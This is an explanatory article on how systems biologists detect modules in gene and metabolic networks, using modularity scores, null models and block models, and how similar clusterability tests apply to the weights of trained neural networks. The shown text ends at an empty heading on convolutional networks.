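# Measuring modularity in trained neural networks with methods from systems biology

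## What is a module, in a cell and in a neural network?

A module is a part of a larger system whose components work closely together and somewhat independently of the rest of the system. Livers and car gearboxes are examples. Cell biologists began using the word in earnest in the late 1990s, because they wanted a unit of description between the single molecule and the whole cell. A few molecules perform a function alone (haemoglobin carries oxygen), but most of a cell's functions come from many kinds of molecule acting together. Biologists have since developed several ways to test whether a cell's networks of genes and chemicals divide into modules, and where the boundaries are.

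Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI, have borrowed some of these tests. Their problem looks similar, since a trained network has thousands to billions of interacting parts and nobody assigned them their jobs. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) notes that people have often regarded what such a network learns as having no internal structure that a person could make out.

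### Three networks drawn as graphs

Most of the tests start from a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) and lines joining pairs of them (edges). An edge may have a direction, shown by an arrow, and it may have a number for its strength.

In a gene regulatory network, each node is a gene and the protein the cell makes from it. Some of these proteins attach to the DNA near other genes and raise or lower how fast the cell reads them. An arrow from gene A to gene B means that A's protein changes B's activity in this way. Biologists also use a looser graph, the co-expression network, in which an undirected edge joins two genes whose activity rises and falls together across many samples. This edge shows only a correlation, which can arise because a third gene drives both.

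A metabolic network is a map of the chemistry by which a cell turns food into energy and building material. In *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*, Guimerà and Amaral make each metabolite (a small molecule in that chemistry) a node, and link two metabolites if some reaction consumes one and produces the other. *Structural Efficiency of Percolated Landscapes in Flow Networks* describes a fuller version with separate nodes for metabolites and reactions, while *Comparison of metabolic states using genome-scale metabolic models* makes the reactions the nodes and links any two that share a substance. The modules found depend partly on whether the network includes water, ATP and other molecules that take part in a huge number of reactions and so connect distant parts of the chemistry. *Comparison of metabolic states* removes about fifty of these molecules before computing any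 links, whereas *Structural Efficiency* keeps them all because its subject is the connectivity of the whole network.

An artificial neural network consists of units, or neurons, in successive layers. Each unit takes the outputs of the units in the layer before, multiplies each by a number (the weight of that connection), adds up the products along with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function $\varphi$. The result is the unit's activation:

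$$a_j = \varphi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the previous layer, $w_{ij}$ the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $b_j$ the bias.

Training sets the weights. It usually begins with random ones, runs examples through the network and sums up the errors in a single number, the loss $L$. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

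$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. Many thousands of such steps produce a trained network. Nobody picks an individual weight. Unless a researcher adds a term to the loss for the purpose, nothing in the procedure rewards modules directly, and any that appear are a side effect of getting the task right.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes how to turn a neural network into a graph. Every unit with at least one non-zero weight becomes a node, including the input pixels and the final outputs. An edge joins two units in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The graph leaves out biases and the sign of each weight, so a connection that excites a unit looks the same as one that suppresses it. It also leaves out the direction of connections, which most researchers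 ignore for simplicity, according to *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019). *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) instead builds its edges from a table of similarities between units, which makes its graph similar to the co-expression network.

The weight graph is much denser than a typical metabolic graph. One graph of the bacterium *E. coli*, in *Hierarchical modularity of nested bow-ties in metabolic networks*, has 934 nodes and 1,437 arrows. A small neural network for reading handwritten digits, with 784 pixel inputs, a single middle layer of 256 units and ten outputs, has 1,050 nodes and 203,264 edges. Most pairs of metabolites share no reaction, so the pattern of missing edges contains much of the information. In the digit reader, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so only the strengths of the edges can distinguish one group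 from another, unless someone first deletes ("prunes") the weak ones. However, researchers can read every weight exactly, while biologists work from incomplete and error-prone maps.

### What biologists mean by the word

Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) observe in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* that most biologists agree modularity exists but define it in many different ways.

The definition closest to the graph is structural: a module is a group of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest. Guimerà and Amaral applied it to the metabolic networks of twelve organisms. For each they searched for the best partition, meaning an assignment of every node to exactly one group, and judged partitions by the score now usually written Q, which is the share of edges inside groups minus the share that chance would put there. They found 15 modules per organism on average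 and 19 in *E. coli*. Edges were typically 100 to 1,000 times denser within modules than between them. The search used no information about what any molecule does. Structural modularity, in this sense, is modularity read from the connections alone. (Anatomists use "structural module" for something else, a body part such as a bone.)

A functional module is a part with a separable job. The ribosome, the particle that assembles a cell's proteins, is a standard example. It brings the necessary reactions together in one place and so keeps them apart from everything else. A functional module can also be spread through the cell. When a yeast cell detects the pheromone of a potential mate, the signal passes along a chain of proteins that respond to one another far more than to anything else nearby, and this chemical selectivity isolates the module. Biochemists have shown directly that a few modules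 are separable by rebuilding protein synthesis and DNA replication in the test tube from purified components. However, the same component may serve different functional modules at different times, which a partition cannot represent.

More often, biologists find functional modules by breaking parts of a system and seeing what goes wrong. Jaeger and Monk (2021), in *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology*, describe a famous screen of mutant flies. It used the kind of defect each mutation caused to classify the genes that divide the embryo into segments, and the classes later turned out to match successive layers of regulation. But they think the approach is severely limited, because it identifies the parts a module needs without explaining, except in the simplest cases, how those parts together produce its behaviour. The counterpart in a neural network is to disable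 units and see which task suffers, or to record from units and see which are active. Functional modularity is modularity identified from what the parts do.

Evolutionary biologists study a different kind of modularity, in the map from genes to traits. Many genes affect more than one trait (pleiotropy). Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, call the map modular if a gene's effects fall mainly on traits that serve the same function. In their diagram, three genes act mostly on traits A to D, three others act mostly on traits E to G, and a few effects cross between the groups. A variational module is a set of traits that vary together under mutation and fairly independently of other traits.

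Wagner and Altenberg open with the fruit-fly gene *eyeless*. In 1995 Halder and colleagues switched this gene on in the wrong tissues and got extra eyes on the flies' wings, legs and antennae. The eyes had cornea, bristles, pigment and light receptors, and they responded electrically to light. A single genetic signal changed where an eye formed but left the relations among its parts intact. Wagner and Altenberg expect this sort of design to make evolution easier, since a mutation that improves one function then does little damage to the others. A loose analogy in a neural network might be a set of abilities that improve or decay together when training changes the weights.

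Finally, developmental modules are units of the growing organism. Insect larvae carry imaginal discs, small pouches of cells that later turn into adult legs, wings or eyes. Winther suggests in *Varieties of Modules* (2001) that biologists may properly count these discs only as developmental modules.

### When the definitions disagree

The definitions often pick out the same thing. A limb, for example, is an anatomical part with its own function and its own course of development. But the definitions can also conflict, as they do in *E. coli*. In *Hierarchical organization of modularity in metabolic networks*, Ravasz, Somera and colleagues grouped the bacterium's metabolites by how many neighbours they share in the graph, then looked closely at the pyrimidines, a family that includes building blocks of DNA and RNA. The method divided the pyrimidine pathways into four clusters. On biochemical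 grounds, one would expect the synthesis of the molecule UMP from glutamine to form a single module, because its reactions follow one another in a line. The next step, which adds one phosphate group to UMP to make UDP, crosses from one cluster to another. A biochemist tracing how the cell makes its pyrimidines would see no reason to draw a boundary there. Both groupings are valid, because the biochemist groups molecules by their role in the cell and the method groups them by their links.

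Modules also match known pathways only loosely across the whole of *E. coli*'s metabolism. Guimerà and Amaral compared their 19 modules with nine major pathways from a standard biochemical database. In 17 of the modules, more than a third of the metabolites belong to a single pathway. This correspondence is real but modest, because nearly two thirds of such a module may lie outside that pathway. The other two modules match no single pathway.

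Two species can also share a module under one definition but not under another. Insect and vertebrate eyes do the same job, and similar genes control their development. Yet they are different anatomical parts and use completely different processes to focus and adjust to light. Winther also cites two species of sea urchin that reach almost identical adult bodies through drastically different developmental modules.

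One response is to build function into the definition. *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks* puts two reactions in the same module if the ratio between their flows is the same in every steady state the network can sustain. Two consecutive reactions with no branch between them qualify, because the second must use up whatever the first produces. Jaeger and Monk go further and would drop wiring as the criterion. They argue that a network's structure limits its behaviour but does not determine it, since even simple wiring can usually support more than one kind of behaviour. They also point out that many subnetworks that perform several functions have no structural modules. They look for modules in a system's activity over time, then ask which components produce each one.

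Research on neural networks has the same ambiguity. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* uses Wiktionary's definition of "modular", in which each module fulfils some function and could be swapped for a similar part. But the paper then clusters a graph of the network's weights, which is structural evidence. *Clustering units in neural networks* warns that the graph-theory sense of the word differs in important ways from the engineer's sense of functionally modular systems.

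### Why modules might make a network easier to understand

Interpretability is the study of how a trained network turns inputs into outputs, in terms a person can follow. A good interpretation lets someone predict what the network will do on new inputs or after a change to one of its parts.

If a network splits into parts, people may be able to study each part alone and then combine the accounts. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* expresses the hope that dividing networks into meaningful clusters will make their workings more interpretable to engineers. A network of 1,000 units, for example, contains 499,500 pairs of units that might interact. If it splits cleanly into ten modules of 100, only 49,500 of those pairs lie inside a module, and there are 45 pairs of modules left to examine. The reduction is far larger when combinations of unit states matter. If each unit is either on or off,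 the whole network has $2^{1000}$ possible states and each module has $2^{100}$, which is still enormous.

Lorenz and colleagues similarly argue that evolution can improve a modular organism one module at a time instead of searching every combination of genes. They begin with Herbert Simon's 1962 parable about two makers of thousand-part watches. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses little work when interrupted. Someone studying a modular network would be in Hora's position, because a finding about one module would still hold whatever they found in the next.

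This works only if a module behaves the same way on its own as it does in the whole system. Jaeger and Monk call that a "brittle assumption". It holds in machines that engineers designed to satisfy it, but in regulatory networks, adding or removing a single connection can completely change what a subnetwork can do. A module with few outside connections may still depend heavily on them.

Even if the parts of a network were perfectly independent, they might still be hard to understand. Suppose someone trains two image classifiers independently and stores them in one file as a single network. The graph has two halves with no edge between them, but anyone who could not explain how either classifier works before the merger still cannot explain it afterwards.

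## How do biologists find modules in a wiring diagram?

Biologists mostly look for the partition with the highest Q, as Guimerà and Amaral did for metabolism. Physicists developed this method for networks of all kinds, from friendships to web pages. The modules it finds are structural, meaning they are defined by the pattern of connections.

### Newman's Q

One could simply score a partition by the share of edges that fall inside its groups. But that share is 100 per cent when all the nodes sit in a single group, as Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, point out. Their score, Q, therefore subtracts the share that would fall inside the groups by chance:

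$$Q=\sum_{s=1}^{k}\left[\frac{e_s}{m}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $m$ the number of edges in the network, and $e_s$ the number of edges with both ends in group $s$. A node's degree is the number of edges attached to it, and $d_s$ is the sum of the degrees in group $s$. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. The second is the share we would expect there if we cut every edge in the middle and rejoined the $2m$ loose ends at random. A fraction $d_s/2m$ of the ends belong to group $s$, so the chance that an edge has both ends there is about $(d_s/2m)^2$. Every node keeps its degree when the ends are rejoined, so subtracting the second term corrects for the edges a group would be expected to contain just because its nodes are well connected.

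Take two triangles joined by one edge. There are 7 edges and so 14 ends. Each triangle has 3 internal edges and a total degree of 7 (six ends from its own edges and one from the bridge). With each triangle as a group,

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7}-\left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] = 2\,(0.429-0.25) = 0.357$$

Putting all six nodes in one group gives a score of 0, and putting each node in its own group gives −0.17. Moving one end of the bridge into the other triangle's group gives 0.12.

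For a graph whose edges have strengths, the same formula works with sums of strengths in place of counts. (Research on neural networks often uses another score, the normalised cut, which measures how much connection weight a partition severs.)

### Searching for the best partition

There are 203 ways to partition six nodes, so a computer can try them all. For ten nodes there are 115,975, and a metabolic network with hundreds of nodes has far too many to try. Researchers therefore use approximate methods that usually find a partition with a high score but cannot guarantee the highest.

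The quickest method is greedy merging. It starts with each node in its own group, joins the two groups whose merger raises the modularity score Q the most, and repeats. It never undoes a merger, so it can't correct an early mistake.

Guimerà and Amaral used simulated annealing, which is slower and more thorough. The program randomly proposes moving one node to another group, merging two groups, or splitting one. It accepts every change that raises Q, and accepts a change that lowers Q by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The "temperature" $T$ starts high, so that the search can escape from a mediocre partition, and then falls by 0.5% at a time. For a network of 473 metabolites, the program proposes about 224,000 single-node moves at each temperature.

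Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, splits the network in two and then splits the pieces. The method uses a table with one entry for each pair of nodes,

$$B_{ij}=A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins the pair and 0 if not, and $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$. Each entry is the actual number of edges minus the number expected by chance. If $s_i$ is +1 for nodes in one group and −1 for nodes in the other, Q for the split is $\frac{1}{4m}\sum_{ij}B_{ij}s_is_j$. Finding the best set of plus and minus ones is very hard, but if the $s_i$ could be any numbers, standard linear algebra would give the answer at once (the leading eigenvector of $B$). Newman computes that vector, puts nodes with positive entries in one group and the rest in the other, and improves the result by moving single nodes. The splitting stops when no further split raises Q.

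The modularity score depends on the search method. Newman compared four methods on a 453-node metabolic network of the worm *C. elegans*, and their scores ranged from 0.402 to 0.435.

### Why raw scores cannot be compared

A network made of two equal groups with no edges between them has a Q of 0.5. Ten such groups give 0.9, and in general $k$ such groups give $1-1/k$. The groups are perfectly separate in every case, so the difference reflects only how many there are. Larger networks tend to have more groups and therefore higher scores.

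Random graphs can also score high. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral consider a graph of 200 nodes in which every pair has a 2 per cent chance of an edge, so nothing in its construction creates modules. A randomly chosen group of about 29 nodes would contain around 8 edges, but there are so many possible partitions that one can typically find a division into seven groups with about 36 edges in each. The formula gives this partition a Q of about 0.49. Newman and Girvan gave 0.3 to 0.7 as the usual range for networks with real community structure, so a high Q alone is not evidence of modules. The problem is worst in sparse networks, where locally dense patches appear more easily by chance (*On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*).

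Biologists therefore compare the real network with a null model, a randomised network that shares some of its properties. The usual method is to pick two edges at random, say A–B and C–D, and swap their ends to make A–D and C–B, which leaves every node's degree unchanged. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* repeats the swaps until the tendency of a node's neighbours to link to one another stops changing. Biologists then run the same search for the best partition on each randomised network.

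*Modular co-evolution of metabolic networks* compared the human metabolic network with 50 randomised versions of it. The real network had a modularity score of 0.887, while the randomised versions averaged 0.780 with a standard deviation of 0.006. The real score is 19 standard deviations above that average, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the randomised average is still 88 per cent of the real score.

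Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon needed to compare networks in their evolution experiments, and rescaled Q for the purpose:

$$Q_m=\frac{Q-Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\text{random}}}$$

A network no more modular than its randomised versions scores 0, and one at the upper limit scores 1. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, averaged $Q$ over 100 randomised networks to get $Q_{\text{random}}$ and set $Q_{\max}$ to $1-1/M$, where $M$ is the number of modules in the real network.

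The correction can reverse a ranking. *Modular organization in the reductive evolution of protein-protein interaction networks* compares networks of interacting proteins in *E. coli* and in *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. In one dataset, *Buchnera* has the higher raw score, 0.460 against 0.409, but its randomised versions also score higher than those of *E. coli*, 0.423 against 0.329. With Parter and colleagues' estimate of the maximum, the normalised scores are about 0.08 for *Buchnera* and 0.13 for *E. coli*, so *E. coli* ranks higher.

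The right null model depends on the question. *Evolution of Networks for Body Plan Patterning* reports a Q of about 0.29 for random gene networks and 0.65 for networks that people designed to be modular. Networks that evolved in simulation without any task reached 0.45, because the way mutations added and removed connections already favoured clusters. A test of whether selection for a function made a network modular should therefore use 0.45 as its baseline rather than 0.29.

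Normalising does not correct for missing data either. Parter and colleagues found higher normalised scores in bacteria from more variable habitats. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (Takemoto, 2013) repeated the analysis on 115 bacteria after biochemists had added many reactions to the database. The networks had on average 59 per cent more metabolites and 69 per cent more links, and the correlation disappeared. It reappeared when Takemoto used the old version of the database.

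### What biologists found in metabolism

Ravasz and colleagues looked for modules without using Q. They began with a puzzle about hubs, the few metabolites such as pyruvate that react with very many others. Hubs tie the whole network together, which seems to rule out separate modules. Yet the neighbours of a metabolite often react with one another too. The clustering coefficient measures this. For a node with $k$ neighbours and $n$ links among those neighbours, it is

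$$C=\frac{2n}{k(k-1)}$$

which is 1 if all the neighbours are linked and 0 if none are. In all 43 organisms they studied, the average was about ten times higher than in a model network of similar size that had hubs but no modules.

Ravasz and colleagues' solution was a hierarchy, with small, tight modules inside larger, looser ones. To build a toy example, they made three copies of a group of four linked nodes and connected the outer nodes of the copies to the centre of the original. They then did the same with the resulting 16 nodes, and so on. The centre of the 16-node module has 13 neighbours and a clustering coefficient of 2/13, and the centre of the 64-node module has 40 neighbours and a coefficient of 2/40. The coefficient falls roughly as $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours, and they found the same decline in the 43 real networks. Part of this decline is arithmetic, though,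 because if a hub's neighbours have only $d$ links each, including the one to the hub, the hub's coefficient cannot exceed $(d-1)/(k-1)$, whether or not the network is a hierarchy.

One method for finding modules in *E. coli*'s metabolic network starts by computing the overlap between each pair of metabolites. This is the number of neighbours the two share, plus one if they are directly linked, all divided by the smaller of their degrees. A standard clustering program then joins the most similar metabolites first, which produces a tree. Most metabolites of a given biochemical class fell on the same branch. The tree has no single correct level to cut it at, so the method gives nested modules, whereas maximising Q gives one flat partition.

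This agreement with textbook biochemistry is reassuring, but it is only partly independent evidence, because biochemists drew the textbook pathways from the same reactions that supply the edges. Guimerà and Amaral also found the modest match with known pathways described earlier, but they had a second test that did not rely on the pathways.

They first gave each metabolite a role, based on two numbers. The within-module degree $z$ says how many standard deviations a node's links inside its own module lie above that module's average. The participation coefficient says how widely a node's links spread over the modules:

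$$P_i=1-\sum_s\left(\frac{\kappa_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

where $\kappa_{is}$ is the number of links from node $i$ to module $s$. A node with all its links in its own module has $P=0$. One with three links to three different modules has $P=0.67$.

| Role | Within-module degree $z$ | Participation $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-peripheral | below 2.5 | up to 0.05 |
| Peripheral | below 2.5 | 0.05 to 0.62 |
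| Non-hub connector | below 2.5 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Non-hub kinless | below 2.5 | above 0.80 |
| Provincial hub | 2.5 or more | up to 0.30 |
| Connector hub | 2.5 or more | 0.30 to 0.75 |
| Kinless hub | 2.5 or more | above 0.75 |

Between 76 and 86 per cent of metabolites in each organism were ultra-peripheral, while others held key positions in the network. N-carbamoyl-L-aspartate, for example, takes part in only three reactions but connects the pyrimidines to the core of metabolism.

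Guimerà and Amaral tested whether a metabolite's role is related to how often it is present in one species but absent from another. They compared only distantly related species, such as a bacterium with an animal, which gave 48 pairs. Provincial hubs were absent more often than non-hub connectors in 44 pairs and less often in two, although the hubs have more links. Guimerà and Amaral's explanation is that a module often contains a detour around a lost hub, while losing a connector may cut the only route between two modules. The 48 pairs reuse the same twelve species, so they provide much less evidence than 48 independent trials would. Still, this is better evidence for the modules than the match with pathways, because the search for high Q didn't use information about other species.

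### Small modules can disappear

Whether two groups are separate modules ought to depend on those two groups. Under Q it also depends on the size of the rest of the network. If $e_{ij}$ edges run between groups $i$ and $j$, merging the two changes Q by

$$\Delta Q=\frac{1}{m}\left(e_{ij}-\frac{d_id_j}{2m}\right)$$

so a merger raises the score whenever there are more edges between the groups than chance would put there. For the two triangles, chance would put $7\times7/14=3.5$ edges between them and there is one, so they stay apart. But as the network grows, $m$ grows and the expected number shrinks. Once it drops below one, a single edge is enough to merge two groups, however tight each of them is.

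This is the resolution limit, which Fortunato and Barthélemy demonstrated in *Resolution limit in community detection* on a ring of 30 cliques. Each clique has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single edge to the next clique. In a drawing, each clique would look like a separate module. But neighbouring cliques share one edge where 0.73 would be expected by chance, so merging the cliques in pairs raises the score from 0.876 to 0.888. With fewer than 22 cliques in the ring, keeping them separate would score higher.

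More generally, they showed that in a network with $m$ links, a module with fewer than about $\sqrt{2m}$ internal links may be several smaller modules merged together. Guimerà and Amaral's *E. coli* network has 574 links, which puts the threshold at about 34. Its 19 modules average at most about 30 internal links each, so the typical module could be a composite.

Fortunato and Barthélemy ran the search again on each module they found in several real networks. This split the 9 modules of the yeast gene regulation network into 57, the 27 of the *E. coli* gene regulation network into 76, and the 4 of the *C. elegans* nervous system into 15. Each of the smaller modules still had more internal edges than expected by chance.

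A partial repair is to multiply the chance term in Q by an adjustable number, which lets the user look for finer or coarser modules. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that low values merge small modules and high values split large ones. When module sizes vary widely, no value avoids both errors, even if other methods find the modules easily.

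### Many partitions score almost the same

Even when the partition with the highest Q is the right one, many others may score almost as well. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) describes a network of $k=20$ equal groups with few edges between them. Merging any connected pair lowers Q by at most $2/k^2=0.005$. There are at least $2^{19}$, or about half a million, ways to combine connected groups into larger ones, and many of them score close to the maximum. This problem gets worse as the number of modules rises, so Q works least well on highly modular networks.

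Good and colleagues then sampled 1,199 partitions of the metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The scores formed a broad, rugged plateau with no clear peak. The plateau would matter little if the high-scoring partitions disagreed only about small modules, so the team kept the few largest modules of each partition, merged the rest, and measured how much the partitions still differed. Most of the disagreement remained, so it concerned the largest modules.

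Guimerà and Amaral had tested the stability of their search by running it 100 times on an artificial network. Nearly every pair of nodes was placed in the same module either every time or never. But that network had only four modules, and merging two of them would lower Q by about 0.04, eight times the drop in the example with 20 groups. The test is therefore limited evidence that the search is stable on metabolic networks with 15 or 19 modules. A metabolite near a boundary might be a connector in one partition and peripheral in another that scores almost as well. The conservation result suggests that the roles are still informative, at least on average.

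The resolution limit can vanish in dense weighted networks. If each module has weak links to all the others, as in the weight graph of a neural network, the weight between any two modules stays close to what chance predicts. However, there are then far more ways to combine modules, so Good and colleagues expect more partitions with nearly equal modularity scores.

### Fitting a model instead

Statisticians have a different approach, which starts with a recipe for generating networks and asks which version of the recipe best explains the one at hand. The standard recipe is the stochastic block model. It assigns each node $i$ to a group $b_i$ and draws an edge between two nodes with a probability that depends only on their groups. The probability of getting a particular network is then

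$$P(A\mid b,p)=\prod_{i<j}p_{b_ib_j}^{A_{ij}}\,(1-p_{b_ib_j})^{1-A_{ij}}$$

where $p_{rs}$ is the chance of an edge between a node in group $r$ and a node in group $s$. A common refinement also lets nodes in the same group have different degrees, so that hubs do not end up in groups of their own.

More groups always fit better, and the fit is perfect when every node has its own group, so the method needs a penalty for complexity. One way to set the penalty is to count the bits needed to describe the network. Groups shorten the description of the edges, but the groups must be described too, so a partition is worth having only if the total gets shorter. For the two triangles, there are 6,435 ways to place 7 edges among six nodes, and specifying one takes 12.7 bits. Given the two groups, with three edges in each and one between them, only 9 possibilities remain, which takes 3.2 bits. This saves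 9.5 bits, but on such a small graph, describing the groups and edge counts takes a similar number of bits, so whether the total gets shorter depends on the coding scheme. Seven edges are weak evidence for two modules, which a Q of 0.357 does not show.

Tiago Peixoto, a physicist who developed much of this approach, argues for it in *Descriptive vs. Inferential Community Detection in Networks* (2023). He says that maximising Q finds modules in pure noise and misses real ones, sometimes in the same network, and that people who want to draw conclusions about a network's structure should stop doing it. In a random graph, a block model returns a single group because describing more groups would take more bits than it saves. The method can also give a probability for each partition instead of picking one, which makes near-ties less of a problem. Simple block models have their own resolution limit,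 since the number of groups they can detect grows only as the square root of the number of nodes. Peixoto's nested version, from 2014, models groups of groups and raises the limit to roughly $N/\log N$ for $N$ nodes.

These are strong objections to Q, but the groups a block model finds aren't always modules. The model groups nodes that connect to the rest of the network in the same way, whether or not they connect to each other. In the digit reader described earlier, if we ignore the strengths and directions of the connections, two groups explain the graph perfectly: the middle units, and the inputs and outputs together, because each input or output links to every middle unit and to nothing else. Neither group has any internal edges, so neither is a module. To find modules in such a network, the model has to include connection strengths, and it may also need a rule that admits only groups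 with strong internal links.

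## Are the weights of trained neural networks clustered?

In the fully connected digit reader described earlier, only weight strengths could separate one group of units from another. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper, Shlomi Hod and colleagues devised a test for such groups and ran it on image classifiers. Many of these networks were more clustered than copies with their weights shuffled. The difference is usually small, though, and some of it may come from how the test turns a network into a graph.

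### From weights to a score

For plain layered networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs), the team used the graph described earlier, in which units are nodes and the absolute values of the weights are edge strengths. Convolutional networks need a different graph. They slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image to detect the same local pattern anywhere in it. Each layer has several channels, and each channel maps where one pattern occurs. The team made each channel a node and set the strength of the edge between two channels to the sum of the absolute weights in the kernel connecting them. The team left out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

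They scored partitions by normalised cut (n-cut) instead of Q:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{s=1}^{k}\frac{W_s}{d_s}$$

Here $W_s$ is the total strength of the edges that leave group $s$, and $d_s$ is the total strength of all the edge ends in the group. A low score means the groups are well separated. In the two triangles joined by one edge (the bridge), each triangle has 7 edge ends, one of which belongs to the bridge, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.286. Moving the node at one end of the bridge into the other triangle's group raises the n-cut to 2/4 + 2/10 = 0.7.

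The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the average share of a group's connection strength that leads to other groups. For the triangles this is 14 per cent. With units assigned at random to twelve equal groups, about eleven twelfths of the strength would lead to other groups, giving an n-cut of about 11.

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is too hard to do exactly, so the team used an approximate method called spectral clustering. It starts from the table

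$$L=D^{-1}(D-A)$$

where $A$ holds the strength of the edge between each pair of nodes and $D$ has each node's total strength on its diagonal. The program computes the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every node a number, and nodes with strong links between them tend to get similar numbers. The program then treats a node's $k$ numbers as its coordinates and groups the nodes that lie close together. For the triangles, the first eigenvector gives all six nodes the same number. The second gives 1, 1 and 0.59 to the nodes of one triangle and −0.59, −1 and −1 to those of the other, which makes the two groups obvious.

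### Absolute and relative clusterability

The n-cut measures what the team calls absolute clusterability. But a network can have a low n-cut just because a few of its weights are large and the rest are near zero, regardless of where the large ones are. To allow for this, the team randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network in the same way, and repeated this 50 times. A network is relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies.

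Their standard MLP had four hidden layers of 256 units each. At initialisation, with random weights, its n-cut for 12 groups was between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86 per cent of a group's connection strength led outside it. The team trained five networks in each of several ways. Some had dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. Others had a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (L1) or of their squares (L2). The team measured each network, then trained it further while deleting its weakest weights until 90 per cent were gone, and measured it again. These are the averages for handwritten digits:

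| Training | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Standard, then pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, then pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, then pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
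| L2 penalty, then pruning | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the standard networks by 1.14 and that of their shuffled copies by 0.98. Most of the drop therefore came from having fewer weights, regardless of their arrangement. Dropout affected the arrangement more. This is surprising because, as *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* points out, one might expect dropout to make each unit draw on many others, since any of them could be switched off.

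Even in the networks with both dropout and pruning, 70 per cent of a group's connection strength leads outside the group, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, the team's earlier paper, describes its pruned networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It also reports a less favourable result for ten MLPs trained without dropout on small greyscale photographs. After pruning, one was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

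The two measures need separate names because they can disagree, as they did for the L1 networks. Before pruning, these networks had an n-cut well below its value at initialisation, so they had become more clusterable in absolute terms. But their shuffled copies had a much lower n-cut still, so the networks were less clusterable than their shuffled copies. Shuffling probably spreads the few remaining strong weights so thinly that some small groups of units are almost disconnected from the rest of the network, and such groups add almost nothing to the n-cut. The team occasionally saw this in trained networks too, and when a few disconnected units gave an L2 network an n-cut near zero, they discarded it and trained another.

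The null model has a weakness. Shuffling a layer's weights does not preserve each unit's total connection strength, so the comparison with shuffled networks partly reflects how evenly the units share the strong weights. When biologists randomise a network by swapping edges, every node keeps its degree.

Pruned MLPs gave similar results when divided into 4, 7 or 10 groups, but with 2 groups none was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies. This is probably because the best way to cut a layered network in two is by depth, since weights run only between neighbouring layers. If weights had the same average size throughout the standard MLP, a cut between its first and second hidden layers would score 0.34, close to the trained networks' scores of 0.31 to 0.33. Shuffling within layers leaves this split intact, so the split is not evidence of learned modules.

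### Does the task affect the clusters?

If clusters form because parts of a network do separate jobs, a task with separable parts should produce more clusters. One experiment tested this using images with two digits squeezed side by side. In one dataset, the digits were different and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which it could do by reading each half separately and combining the results at the end. In the other, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to identify it.

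After pruning, the networks that added digits had an average n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies, a gap of 0.72. The networks that named a single digit averaged 8.92, compared with 9.04 for their shuffled copies, a gap of 0.12. When pictures of clothing replaced the digits, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, and the networks for the separable task had the higher n-cut, so the results only weakly support the idea.

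The team also trained MLPs on 60,000 images of pure noise with random labels, which the networks could not learn. After pruning, their n-cut averaged 9.34, against 9.33 for the shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels, and their n-cut averaged 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffled copies. So training steps alone do not produce relative clusterability in these networks, but memorising arbitrary labels does. Like the networks that evolved without a task in the previous section, these networks are a useful baseline, because they show that clusters needn't reflect any structure in the task.

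### Convolutional networks

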